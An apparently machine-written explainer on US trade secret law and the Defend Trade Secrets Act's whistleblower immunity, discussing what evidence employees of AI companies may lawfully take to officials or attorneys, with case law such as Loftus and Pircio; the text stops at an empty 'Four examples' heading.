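# Trade secret law and what evidence AI employees may lawfully take to authorities

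## What a trade secret is and which laws govern an employee who reports

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Source code, chemical formulas and customer lists are common examples. Unlike a patent, a trade secret needs no registration and lasts as long as it stays secret. State law provided most trade secret protection in the United States until 2016, when Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), which lets owners sue under federal law as well.

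An employee who suspects that their AI company is breaking the law will often need material of this kind to prove it to the authorities. Besides trade secret law, the employee's contract with the company, property law and criminal law also apply. These differ in what they forbid and who can enforce them, and a defence under one may not protect the employee under another.

### The definition applied to AI material

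Section 1839 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines a trade secret under federal law. The definition covers all forms of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, including compilations, methods, programs and codes, if the information meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also derive independent economic value from being unknown to other people who could profit from its disclosure or use, and who cannot readily find it out by proper means. Before 2016, the second condition referred to "the public" instead of people who could profit. Since Congress changed the wording, what matters in practice is mostly whether competitors know the information or could readily find it out.

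Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, easily qualify as trade secrets if the company has kept them secret, because anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. Weights that a company has published for anyone to download are not secret. Training code also qualifies, except for any parts taken from open-source projects. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to AI companies by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, lists proprietary code, model architectures, training data, optimization methods and deployment strategies as typical trade secrets in the industry.

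A run log, the record a training run leaves behind, may contain the settings that made the run succeed or show which ideas failed, and a rival could save a great deal of money by reading it. The same log may also show that a certain account started a certain job at two in the morning. That entry could be all of the evidence, and it is worth nothing to a rival. Detailed scores and test methods from unpublished evaluations may also help a competitor, but the bare fact that a model failed a safety test before release probably helps much less.

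An executive's message ordering a misuse is the weakest candidate for trade secret protection. It is business information, and the company has probably kept it in a private channel, but it is hard to see what a competitor would build with it. If the message also sets out the technical plan, the plan may qualify even though the order does not.

### Whether proof of wrongdoing can be a secret

The executive's message raises a more general doubt about whether the law protects evidence of wrongdoing as a trade secret at all. Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, argue that it should not. They write that information about a company's negligence or malfeasance fails the ordinary tests because competitors cannot take it and use it in their own business. A rival may mention the scandal to customers, but that is not the kind of value the statutes cover. They also argue that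 only the owner of a trade secret can sue under the DTSA, and that it is odd to speak of owning the fact that one broke the law, since nobody could sell or license such a fact.

The argument is good, but an employee can't rely on it much. Graves and Katyal knew of no dispute of this kind in which anyone had raised the ownership point. They also concede that the information underlying a violation may be a trade secret even when the fact of the violation is not. A company has no secret in having polluted a river, for example, but the formula of the pollutant may be one. Evidence of AI misuse will often raise the same problem. The fact that a company trained a model for a forbidden purpose isn't a trade secret, but the log that proves it also records how to train the model, which may be one. A company can also claim a collection of documents as a secret, even where no single document would qualify,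 because the definition includes "compilations".

Companies do make such claims. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, mentions the drug maker Merck's attempts to shield data on the harms of its drug Vioxx. Congress also seems to have assumed that evidence of a violation can be a trade secret. The DTSA, at 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to officials or an attorney in order to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity would have little point if proof of a violation could never be a trade secret. It is therefore prudent for an employee to assume that technical evidence is a trade secret, regardless of what it proves.

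A message that does not meet the statutory definition of a trade secret may still be confidential under the employee's contract, because confidentiality agreements usually cover far more than trade secrets.

### Looking, copying and handing over

Trade secret law prohibits misappropriation, which means acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret by improper means or without consent. Under the U.S. Code, improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. They do not include reverse engineering, independent derivation or any other lawful way of getting the information. An employee who gathers evidence normally does three separate things, and the definition applies differently to each.

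An engineer who reads a log in the ordinary course of the job acquires the information with the company's consent, which does not violate trade secret law. Using a false pretext to get a colleague to open a restricted folder is misrepresentation, which the law treats as an improper means of acquiring information. Opening a system without permission, even for a good reason, also brings in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal computer-crime law, which punishes access to a computer without authorization or beyond it. The DTSA's immunity expressly does not limit liability for unlawful access.

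The civil definition of misappropriation does not mention copying, so an owner who sues over copies alone must show that the employee acquired the trade secret by improper means. The owner typically argues that an employee who moves a file to a private account breaches a duty of secrecy and so acquires the file improperly. A contract claim is simpler. Menell (2017) observes in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* that employers of all types routinely require staff to sign nondisclosure agreements and to return confidential information when they leave. An employee who keeps a copy breaks that promise, and the employer need not show that the copy contains a trade secret.

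Employers also plead conversion, the civil wrong of taking or keeping another person's property in a way that seriously interferes with the owner's control of it. The claim fits paper files better than digital copies, because a company whose files are copied still has the originals. In *Unum Group v. Loftus*, a 2016 case that Graves and Katyal discuss, a company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his attorney. It sued for conversion and under the DTSA and Massachusetts trade secret law, and the court ordered him to return or destroy the documents while the case was pending.

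An employee who gives a secret file to an outsider without the company's consent, knowing of the duty to keep it secret, meets the civil definition of misappropriation, whatever the motive. Congress wrote the immunity for this kind of act. The U.S. Code bars liability for "the disclosure of a trade secret" and does not mention acquiring or copying one. Giving the company's secrets to the government may therefore have the clearest protection, even though it looks like the most dangerous step, while the copying that came before it has weaker protection.

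The consequences depend on which law the employee has broken:

| Body of law | Acts it can reach | Who enforces it | What the employee faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil trade secret law | Improper acquisition; disclosure or use without consent | The owner; the Attorney General, for an injunction | Injunction, damages, sometimes the owner's legal fees |
| Contract | Any of the three, depending on its terms | The employer | Dismissal, damages, an order to return the files |
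| Conversion | Taking or keeping property | The owner | Damages, usually the value of the property |
| Computer-crime law (CFAA) | Access without authorization or beyond it | Federal prosecutors; the employer, in a civil suit | Fine or prison; damages |
| Criminal theft of trade secrets | Taking, copying or passing on, with intent to benefit someone other than the owner and knowledge that the owner will be harmed | Federal prosecutors | Fine, up to 10 years in prison, or both |

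States have theft laws of their own, which their own prosecutors enforce.

Under the DTSA, a court may award the owner's actual loss plus the other side's unjust gain, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court may award up to twice that amount in additional damages. The owner must sue within three years of when it discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation.

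In extraordinary circumstances, an owner can also ask a judge to have property seized before the employee knows about the case. Under the U.S. Code, the judge must find, among other things, that the person would evade an ordinary court order and would hide or destroy the material if warned. The owner must also be likely to prove that the person used improper means or conspired to use them. Federal officers carry out the seizure, the court keeps what they take, and a hearing normally follows within seven days. An owner has little basis for seeking a seizure against an employee who reads only what the job allows and hides nothing.

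### The suits over departing AI staff

AI companies have recently made frequent use of these laws against people who went to rivals. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. The complaint alleges that Li copied secrets about the Grok model to his own devices three days before resigning to join OpenAI, and that he later admitted it in writing, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Li has denied wrongdoing, and OpenAI says he never worked there, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. In June 2026 a judge permanently dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything or knew that he might have. The next month Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees over hardware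 secrets, under both the DTSA and the employees' own agreements, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). OpenAI and the two employees deny the allegations. In October OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. KSL's *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files about unreleased device* describes a court filing alleging that a departing OpenAI employee sent more than 100 files to a personal account and later gave Apple's senior leaders a presentation on the product. Apple said it had found no evidence of this. OpenAI filed counterclaims over the accusation on November 27, and Apple again denied it, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports. None of these employees was reporting wrongdoing, so the cases do not test the immunity.

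When an employee sends a file to a personal account, the transfer looks the same in a security log whether the employee plans to give the file to a competitor or a regulator. Counihan and colleagues advise AI companies to watch valuable employees more closely when they show signs of leaving, and to have lawyers and forensic experts ready. An employee who copies files for an honest reason can expect the company to notice and, at first, to suspect theft.

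### Immunity and protection from retaliation

"Whistleblower protection" can mean at least two things. Immunity is a defence the employee can use if the company or a prosecutor brings a case over the disclosure. An anti-retaliation law forbids an employer to punish someone for reporting, and lets the employee sue the company if it does. The usual remedies are money or the old job back.

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code as the most important anti-retaliation law for AI staff. The section protects workers who report a violation of any law or regulation to a government agency or within the company. No federal statute gives private-sector employees such general protection. Federal laws cover only particular industries and subjects, such as railroad safety and food safety, and outside those areas employees depend on state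 law.

So an employee can easily have immunity without protection from retaliation. Suppose an engineer in a state that offers little such protection gives a run log to an attorney, in confidence, solely to report a suspected crime. The company cannot win a trade secret claim over that disclosure, but it may still be able to fire the engineer, because the DTSA's immunity does not forbid dismissal. State courts sometimes intervene when a firing violates a clear public policy, but LawAI warns that even a lawyer will find it hard to predict when.

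The opposite can happen under laws that protect reports of danger as well as reports of crime. Illinois, for instance, protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it breaks no law. An employee there who sends secret evaluation results to a state agency to warn of a lawful but dangerous release may be safe from dismissal. But the company could still sue over the secrets in the results, because the immunity requires a suspected violation of law.

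An employee with both kinds of protection can still be sued, because the immunity bars liability only under trade secret law. Graves and Katyal found that in at least some cases since 2016, employers had sued whistleblowers in contract or tort without mentioning trade secrets, presumably to keep the immunity out of the case. Many states' trade secret acts displace other tort claims that rest on the same facts, so Graves and Katyal suggest that an employee's lawyer can argue that a tort claim such as conversion is really a trade secret claim and that the immunity applies. This argument does not defeat a claim for breach of contract.

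## The federal immunity for confidential disclosure

Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), an individual is not criminally or civilly liable under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, if the individual does so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The subsection also protects a person who discloses a trade secret in a court document filed under seal. Courts have disagreed about what an employee must show to get this protection and how early in a lawsuit it is available.

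### The text it replaced

Federal law already had an exception for reporting before 2016. When Congress made trade secret theft a federal crime in 1996, it added that the new chapter did not prohibit reporting a suspected violation of law to a government body with "lawful authority with respect to that violation" (the wording is in the notes to the U.S. Code). An employee therefore had to know which agency was in charge of a problem before reporting it. The exception had no effect on state trade secret law. It also did not mention attorneys, so it did not protect someone who showed a lawyer the evidence to get an opinion on whether to report.

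In a state lawsuit, the employee could rely only on a public policy exception that judges had developed case by case. Peter Menell, the Berkeley law professor who studied this exception in his 2017 article, describes its weakness in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act*, an essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Whether the exception applied depended on the nature of the information, why the person disclosed it and how they had obtained it. Some courts also made employees prove that they had handed over only relevant information. Nobody without legal training could judge in advance whether the exception would apply, and an employee who guessed wrong had to pay for a trade secret defence.

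Menell proposed a fixed procedure instead. The employee gives the secret to a trusted intermediary, either an official or an attorney, who already has a legal duty to keep it, so that law enforcement can see the evidence without exposing it to competitors. Senators Patrick Leahy and Charles Grassley wrote an amendment along these lines, which the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously supported in January 2016. Grassley said that whistleblowers "won't be slapped with allegations of trade secret theft" when they expose misconduct responsibly. The DTSA, including the immunity, became law on May 11, 2016.

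| | Exception before May 2016 | § 1833(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Law it lifts | The federal trade secret chapter only | All federal and state trade secret law |
| Recipients | A government body with authority over the violation | Any federal, state or local official, or an attorney |
| Confidentiality | No condition | The disclosure must be in confidence |
| Purpose | Reporting | Solely reporting or investigating |
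| Court filings | No mention | Protected if under seal |

The change also left the employee worse off in some respects. It added a confidentiality requirement and the word "solely", which has caused much of the trouble since.

### Who may disclose, and to whom

The immunity protects "an individual", which in legal usage ordinarily means a human being, not a company. The individual need not be an employee. A freelance tester whom an AI company pays to look for weaknesses in its models can rely on the immunity, but an evaluation firm hired for the same work probably can't. Former staff are also covered, since nothing in the statute ends the protection when the job ends.

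The recipient may be any federal, state or local government official, including one at a standards agency that cannot prosecute anyone. Congress dropped the old condition about lawful authority, so an engineer who takes a run log to the wrong agency has the same immunity as one who takes it to the right agency. The statute does not define "official", though, and an employee has no good reason to risk disclosing to someone who may not qualify, such as an unpaid member of an advisory board.

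The disclosure may reach the official "directly or indirectly", which allows for a go-between, usually a lawyer. It is less clear whether a friend or a campaign group could act as one, because the employee must still make the disclosure in confidence, and a judge might decide that the friend, not the official, received the secret.

The statute does not qualify the term "an attorney". The attorney need not take the case, and no report or lawsuit has to follow. Because the statute also covers "investigating", an employee who does not yet know whether the company has broken the law can show a lawyer the evidence to find out. This may be the provision's most useful feature for employees of AI companies, where the law is new and the facts are technical.

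Few lawyers can read a run log, but the statute does not mention technical experts. A lawyer who shows the log to an outside engineer can argue that the engineer is part of the lawyer's confidential investigation, though the statute's text does not settle the point. An employee who consults an engineer directly, without a lawyer, cannot make that argument.

### "In confidence" and "solely"

The statute also leaves "in confidence" undefined. A private submission to an investigator clearly fits the phrase better than a comment on a public docket, but sending material to a government agency is not always enough. In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor*, a 2018 federal case in California, an employee used confidential company documents in complaints to a state agency. The court refused to dismiss the trade secret claim against her, partly because it could not tell whether she had complained in confidence.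 A later judge recounts the case in *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021, available on Justia). An employee is safer with a dated record of who received the material and on what terms.

In the statute, "solely" describes the purpose of the disclosure, which can differ from the employee's motives. An employee can give a log to a lawyer purely for investigation while also disliking the manager it incriminates or hoping for a reward. "Solely" can be read more strictly, so that either motive would forfeit the immunity, but that reading would fit poorly with other federal law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people whose tips lead to successful cases, and the False Claims Act gives those who expose fraud on the government a share of the money it recovers. Congress can hardly have meant to expose people to trade secret suits for responding to incentives it created. In *Pircio*,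 the court held that impure motives made no difference where the company had not alleged any disclosure wider than the statute allows.

Having a second use for the documents puts the immunity at greater risk than having a second motive. If an employee gives files to a lawyer partly to investigate a crime and partly to gain leverage in a pay dispute, the word "solely" in the statute seems to exclude the disclosure.

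The immunity can apply even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, because the statute refers to a "suspected" violation and does not say that the suspicion must be reasonable. But an employee who cannot name any law the company might have broken is in a weak position, and not every misuse of an AI model is illegal.

### Sealed filings and retaliation suits

The clause on court documents protects the disclosure of a trade secret in a complaint or other document in a lawsuit "or other proceeding", if the person files it under seal. The clause does not repeat the word "solely" or mention a suspected violation, so filing under seal is the only condition. IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020), which advises companies, points out that a filing without a seal gives the owner a strong argument that the immunity fails as a matter of law. An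 employee who files publicly by mistake could therefore lose the immunity for that filing.

A separate paragraph covers employees who sue an employer for retaliating against them because they reported a suspected violation. They may disclose the trade secret to their attorney and use it in the case, as long as they file every document containing it under seal and do not otherwise disclose it except under a court order. Unlike the main immunity, this paragraph covers "use" as well as disclosure. It does not create a right to sue for retaliation, which must come from another law.

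### The employer's duty to give notice

An employer must describe the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs the use of trade secrets or other confidential information, or refer the employee to a policy document that sets out how to report suspected violations. "Employee" here includes contractors and consultants. The duty applies to contracts signed or updated after May 11, 2016, so it covers nearly everyone who now works in AI.

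An employer that fails to give an employee the required notice of the immunity cannot recover exemplary damages (the extra award for willful and malicious misappropriation) or attorney fees from that employee under the DTSA. In *Xoran v. Luick*, a 2017 case that IPWatchdog discusses, an employer lost both remedies this way but kept the rest of its claim. A missing notice does not void the confidentiality agreement, and the company can still sue for its actual losses or ask for an injunction.

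The penalty also applies only to awards under the federal act, so a company that sues under state trade secret law alone can still ask for whatever extra damages the state allows. This limit may matter more than it used to, because JD Supra's *January Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* reports that owners have relied more on state-law-only claims in federal court over the past two years. But the immunity itself covers state trade secret law too, and it applies whether or not the employer mentioned it.

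### What the text leaves out

The immunity covers only the disclosure of a secret, and only liability under trade secret law, so it does not bar claims for breach of contract, conversion or violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Under paragraph (b)(5), the subsection does not authorize any act that other law forbids, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means", or limit liability for it, except where the subsection expressly provides otherwise. An employee who breaks into a colleague's account to get proof and then gives it confidentially to the FBI has immunity for the disclosure but not for the break-in.

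The immunity covers disclosures only to listed recipients, and journalists are not among them. Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) describes *UL LLC v. Callington*, in which a company sued a whistleblower for breaking the confidentiality terms of employment agreements by giving corporate information to the media. The whistleblower asked the court to dismiss the case on public policy grounds. In August 2025 a federal judge in Illinois held that disclosure to the media was not protected reporting under federal or state law. The claim was for breach of contract, so the ruling does not interpret § 1833(b), but the text of that section would not protect an employee who goes to the press either.

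The list also excludes foreign officials. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and the European Commission's AI Office would understand a worrying evaluation result, but they are not federal, state or local officials. Disclosure to them also carries a criminal risk that disclosure to a journalist usually does not. Section 1831 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to copy or pass on a trade secret without authorization, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or one of its instruments. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a fine of $5 million. Unlike the ordinary theft offence, it does not require an intent to give anyone an economic benefit. A prosecution over a sincere safety report to an allied regulator seems unlikely, but the immunity would not prevent it. An American employee who wants to inform a foreign regulator should ask a lawyer first, and that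 conversation is protected.

The list also excludes family and friends. It excludes union representatives and whistleblower advocacy groups unless the person who receives the material is an attorney.

### The ruling in *Loftus*

The process proved less simple than Congress had expected in the first reported decision, *Unum Group v. Loftus*. Timothy Loftus had worked for Unum, a large insurer, since 1985, and had been its director of disability insurance benefits since 2004. In September 2016 the company's lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation into how it handled claims. Afterward, surveillance video showed him leaving the office outside working hours with boxes of documents. He also took a laptop. Unum asked for everything back, and he returned the laptop but kept the documents.

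Loftus's lawyer said that the documents might be evidence in government inquiries into Unum and that Loftus had secured them so that nobody could destroy them. In October the lawyer added that Loftus had handed them over to get advice on his legal position toward his employer and on whether Unum was complying with its settlement with regulators. Unum sued four days later. According to Mondaq's *DTSA Immunity*, Loftus did not deny that he had removed the documents without permission or that they contained trade secrets. He asked the court to dismiss the case on the basis of the immunity.

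Judge Timothy Hillman denied the motion to dismiss on December 6, 2016. On such a motion, a court must take the facts in the complaint as true, and Unum's complaint did not show what Loftus had taken, whether his lawyer had received all of it, or whether he planned to use it for anything besides an investigation. Loftus had not filed a whistleblower suit that might have answered these questions. The court also could not tell which violation of law he suspected.

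The judge then granted Unum an injunction. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the order required Loftus and his lawyer to deliver all of the documents to the court, destroy every copy and make no new ones. Loftus could not give documents to any third party without the court's permission, and the order made no exception for the government. He and his lawyer also had to state under oath whether anyone else had received any of them, and in what circumstances.

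No court decided whether Loftus had immunity. The docket on PacerMonitor, a court-records service, shows that the case ended by agreement in February 2017, four months after it began. The two sides jointly asked the court to release the documents, and the judge agreed.

### *Christian*, *Argos* and related cases

An employee first defeated a DTSA claim with the immunity in 2018, in *Christian v. Lannett*. Seyfarth Shaw's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) recounts the unusual facts. Wendy Christian sued Lannett for sex and disability discrimination after the company dismissed her in January 2015. During discovery, when each side must show the other its evidence, she produced more than 22,000 pages of company documents that she had kept and given to her attorneys. Lannett responded with a counterclaim under the DTSA, the CFAA and state law,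 alleging that she had disclosed secrets to her attorneys and her husband.

Christian's alleged disclosure to her husband dated from 2013, before the DTSA existed, so it could not support a claim under the act. Otherwise, the immunity would not have protected her, because a husband is not among the recipients it covers. The court held that Christian was immune for giving the documents to her attorneys, because she did so under the court's own discovery order in a lawsuit about violations of federal employment law. It also observed that Lannett had offered no facts suggesting that she or her lawyers meant to show the secrets to anyone except Lannett, which already owned them.

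Seyfarth Shaw sees no contradiction between the two rulings, because Unum had sued first and the judge could consider only its version of events, whereas the court in Christian's case could also read Christian's own lawsuit. This explanation is correct but incomplete. The courts also disagreed about which side should lose out when the company's pleading doesn't show what the employee planned to do with the documents. The first court counted the gap in Unum's complaint against Loftus, while the second counted the lack of any sign of an improper plan in Lannett's counterclaim against the company. An employee's chances may depend heavily on which approach a judge takes.

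Filing a whistleblower suit does not guarantee success either. Christopher Young worked for Argos, a concrete company, which later alleged in a complaint that he had secretly printed and photographed its documents and recorded conversations. In 2013 he accused Argos of price fixing in a *qui tam* suit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf. Federal and state authorities investigated but did not take up the case, and Young's attorney moved to dismiss the suit in 2016. Argos fired Young at about the same time, and he joined a competitor. Two years later Argos sued him and the competitor over trade secrets.

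Young said he had copied the documents for his attorney, to investigate and report the price fixing. In 2019 a federal court in Georgia refused to dismiss the claim on that ground, because at that stage it had to accept Argos's allegation that much of what Young had taken had nothing to do with price fixing. Berman Fink Van Horn's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update* (2020) calls the ruling sound on the record before the judge, but warns that companies could almost always get past the immunity if they only had to allege that some of the documents were irrelevant, since hardly anyone gathers only relevant pages. The law firm also suspects that Argos was retaliating, given how long it waited to sue.

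Under *Argos*, the amount an employee copies can be evidence of purpose. If an engineer gives a lawyer one run log that shows an unauthorized job, that suggests the purpose was to investigate. If the engineer also hands over the model weights, the company can ask what they were for. Section 1833(b) has no rule about quantity, and courts have developed separate tests for how much an employee may copy. But a large, indiscriminate collection still makes it harder to prove under § 1833(b) that the disclosure was "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

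The opinion on Justia mentions two more cases that help show the immunity's limits. In *Garcia v. Vertical Screen* (2020), an employee had sent company documents to a personal email account. The court would not apply the immunity at the outset because the pleadings did not show whether he had given the documents to his attorney or whether he had taken them to investigate anything unlawful. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff*, a trial court in Utah held that the immunity protected the defendants' disclosure of material to counsel and the Justice Department, but not their alleged use of the same material to attract patients and encourage malpractice claims. The case also went to the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which ruled on other grounds without addressing the immunity.

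### The employee's victory in *Pircio*

*FirstEnergy v. Pircio* (2021) is the fullest judicial reading of the immunity among these cases and the most favourable to employees. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that helped the power company FirstEnergy comply with financial reporting law. In July 2020, federal prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives in a corruption case that implicated a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Pircio downloaded FirstEnergy files from the two companies' shared workspace and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the SEC. The companies alleged that he took 57 files, some of them unrelated to his work, after Clearsulting dismissed him on July 30.

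On August 20 Clearsulting told Pircio to delete whatever he had. His lawyer replied by letter the next day that Pircio had shared the documents only with the lawyer and, through the lawyer, with government officials. The companies sued and attached the letter to their complaint. This was a mistake, because the letter closely followed the wording of § 1833(b), and a judge may consider attachments to a complaint on a motion to dismiss. The companies' own filing therefore gave the court the facts that had been missing in *Loftus*.

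The companies argued that discovery might reveal some other purpose. Judge J. Philip Calabrese answered that speculation was not enough. The companies had not alleged a disclosure to anyone outside the statute's list, and nothing in their complaint suggested that Pircio had acted for any reason except whistleblowing.

Their better argument was that the immunity mentions only disclosure, so they could still sue Pircio for how he acquired the files. They cited paragraph (b)(5) in support. The judge rejected this argument, reasoning that acquiring a trade secret is misappropriation only if the person uses "improper means". The statutory list of such means includes breach of a duty of secrecy, but not exceeding one's permissions on a computer system. The only breach of secrecy the complaint showed was the disclosure to the lawyer and the government, which the immunity covers. The judge also noted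 that paragraph (b)(5) uses the term "unauthorized means" rather than "improper means", and concluded that it preserves claims under other laws, such as the CFAA, without narrowing the immunity from trade secret claims.

The result is sensible. As the judge observed, it would be close to nonsense for an immunity to cover giving documents to a lawyer but not having them in the first place. The reasoning is weaker, because the definition says that improper means "includes" the listed acts, and a list introduced that way is normally not complete. The judge also noted that the complaint never used the word "theft", which the next company to sue will surely include. A trial court's ruling does not bind other judges, so an employee elsewhere could face a judge who finds the companies' reading of (b)(5) more natural.

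Pircio also won most of the argument over his contract, for a reason that other employees may be able to use. Because his employment agreement repeated the immunity's language, the judge held that Clearsulting could not sue him for breach of contract to the extent that his conduct was protected activity under § 1833(b). The notice rule pushes employers to write the immunity into confidentiality agreements, which gives employees a contractual argument that the statute alone does not provide. That argument may help an employee more than the rule's official penalty does. A company could reply that the clause only informs the employee about federal law and is not a promise, or it could keep the language out of the contract by cross-referencing a policy document. Even so, an employee of an AI company should look for this clause before assuming that the contract forbids what the statute allows.

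The judge also dismissed the CFAA claim, based on the Sixth Circuit's narrow reading of that computer-crime law and Clearsulting's concession that Pircio was not a hacker. The immunity was not a basis for this dismissal, and Pircio had not argued that it applied. The case does not establish that people may log in after losing a job. The judge dismissed the remaining state-law claims without deciding them, so the companies could still bring them in an Ohio court, and Pircio had already agreed to an injunction.

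### Immunity from suit or a defence to prove

Menell argues that *Loftus* was wrong because an immunity is supposed to end a case before it gets going. He relies on *Saucier v. Katz*, a 2001 case about excessive force by federal agents, in which the Supreme Court called the officers' qualified immunity an "immunity from suit" rather than a "mere defense" to liability and told courts to resolve it as early as possible. Congress used the word "immunity" in the DTSA and required employers to tell employees about it. If an owner can force an employee through discovery just by questioning the employee's motives, the employee bears the heavy burden that the provision was meant to remove. JD Supra reports that trade secret cases that reached trial between 2023 and 2025 took a median of 1,124 days, or just over three years.

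Menell would have the employee state under oath that the disclosure went only to officials or an attorney, in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. To continue its suit, the company would then need concrete evidence to the contrary. He also objects to the weight the judge gave to the absence of a whistleblower suit. Under the False Claims Act, a person files the complaint under seal and does not serve it on the company while the government investigates. An employee who has done what the act requires may therefore be unable to point to the lawsuit that would satisfy a judge like Hillman.

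Judge Hillman's position is stronger than this criticism suggests. The heading of § 1833(b) reads "immunity from liability", and its main sentence says an individual shall not be "held" liable. *Saucier* distinguished immunity from suit from a defence to liability, and the DTSA's wording is closer to the defence. The provision also has conditions, and the employee holds most of the facts needed to show that they are met. Only Loftus and his lawyer knew what was in the boxes and where it had gone. The lawyer's letter also listed two reasons for the handover, one of them advice on Loftus's position toward his employer, which leaves real doubt that the disclosure was "solely" for reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. If a bare assertion were enough, an engineer leaving for a rival could give a copy of everything to a lawyer, keep another, and have the trade secret case dismissed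 before anyone looked for the second copy.

Even people on the employees' side accept part of this. Virginia Qui Tam Law, a blog on whistleblower litigation, agrees that the provision is an affirmative defence, which the defendant must raise and prove, and that courts can almost never decide such defences on a motion to dismiss. Judge Calabrese said the same in *Pircio* before ruling for the employee. He called the case unusual because the companies' own pleadings established the defence. The law firm Troutman (2019) found that the few decisions up to then had mostly required the employee to establish each element through discovery.

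Section 1833(a) gives employees a better argument than Menell's analogy with police officers, because it provides that the federal chapter does not "create a private right of action" for a disclosure that complies with the immunity. A company that sues under the DTSA over such a disclosure would then have no federal claim at all, rather than a claim the employee has a good defense against. However, the provision does not specify who must prove compliance, and it does not apply to claims under state trade secret law.

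Under the statute's text, the courts are probably right that the employee has to raise the immunity and support it with facts. But that doesn't mean the employee must wait three years. An employee can answer the complaint, attach a sworn account of who received the documents, and ask for summary judgment, which a court can grant before trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. A judge can also limit discovery at first to where the documents went. Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* suggests that Loftus might have won by answering Unum's complaint and then seeking judgment on the pleadings, which would have put his side of the story before the judge. These procedures give the employee much of what Menell wants without courts having to add an oath procedure that the statute does not contain.

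The injunction in *Loftus* is harder to defend than the refusal to dismiss. A judge who does not yet know whether an employee is a whistleblower or a thief has good reason to secure the documents. But the order also stopped Loftus from giving them to the government without permission, and it made him tell Unum in the affidavit whether he already had. The court could have protected Unum's secrets just as well with an exception for confidential disclosure to officials, which Congress had said trade secret law should not punish.

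The immunity also applies to criminal trade secret law, but the timing is worse for the employee because a person under investigation has no complaint to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *2024 Trade Secret Update* (2024) observes that before charges are filed, the US Attorney's Office has full discretion over whether to recognize the immunity. In March 2024, the office for the Northern District of California, which covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley, began a pilot program that explains more clearly how it will use that discretion for people who voluntarily report crimes. Such a policy does not bind prosecutors in other districts or stop a company from suing.

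## Which kinds of AI misuse may be reported under the law

The federal immunity covers a disclosure only if the employee makes it to report or investigate a "suspected violation of law". Much of what worries people inside AI companies is legal, so an employee and their lawyer have to work out early which law, if any, the conduct may have broken. California also protects some employees who report a danger when no law has been broken, but it protects them only from retaliation.

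### Matching a fact to a law

Section 1833(b) does not limit "law" to federal law or to crimes, so a suspected breach of a state civil statute is enough. The suspect can also be someone other than the company, such as an executive who steals from it. But a breach of company policy or of a public promise does not count by itself. In September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to internal controls and outside auditors. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes the accord as one of several voluntary measures, so a company that ignored it would not necessarily break any law.

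A lawyer usually starts with what the employee saw, looks for statutes that apply to the company, and compares the evidence with each element of the violation. The immunity doesn't require proof of every element, but writing down the suspected violation still helps, because the judge in *Loftus* could not tell what it was and refused to dismiss the case.

For the largest AI companies, the first statute to check is often California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*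 counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as large. That count is almost certainly too low now.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, which turns some of the company's promises into legal duties. An employee with an internal record that contradicts a published promise can now report a suspected violation of law rather than only a broken promise. The state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, but a smaller frontier developer that lies about its risks still violates the act, and the immunity covers reports of suspected violations whether or not they carry a penalty.

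### Four examples

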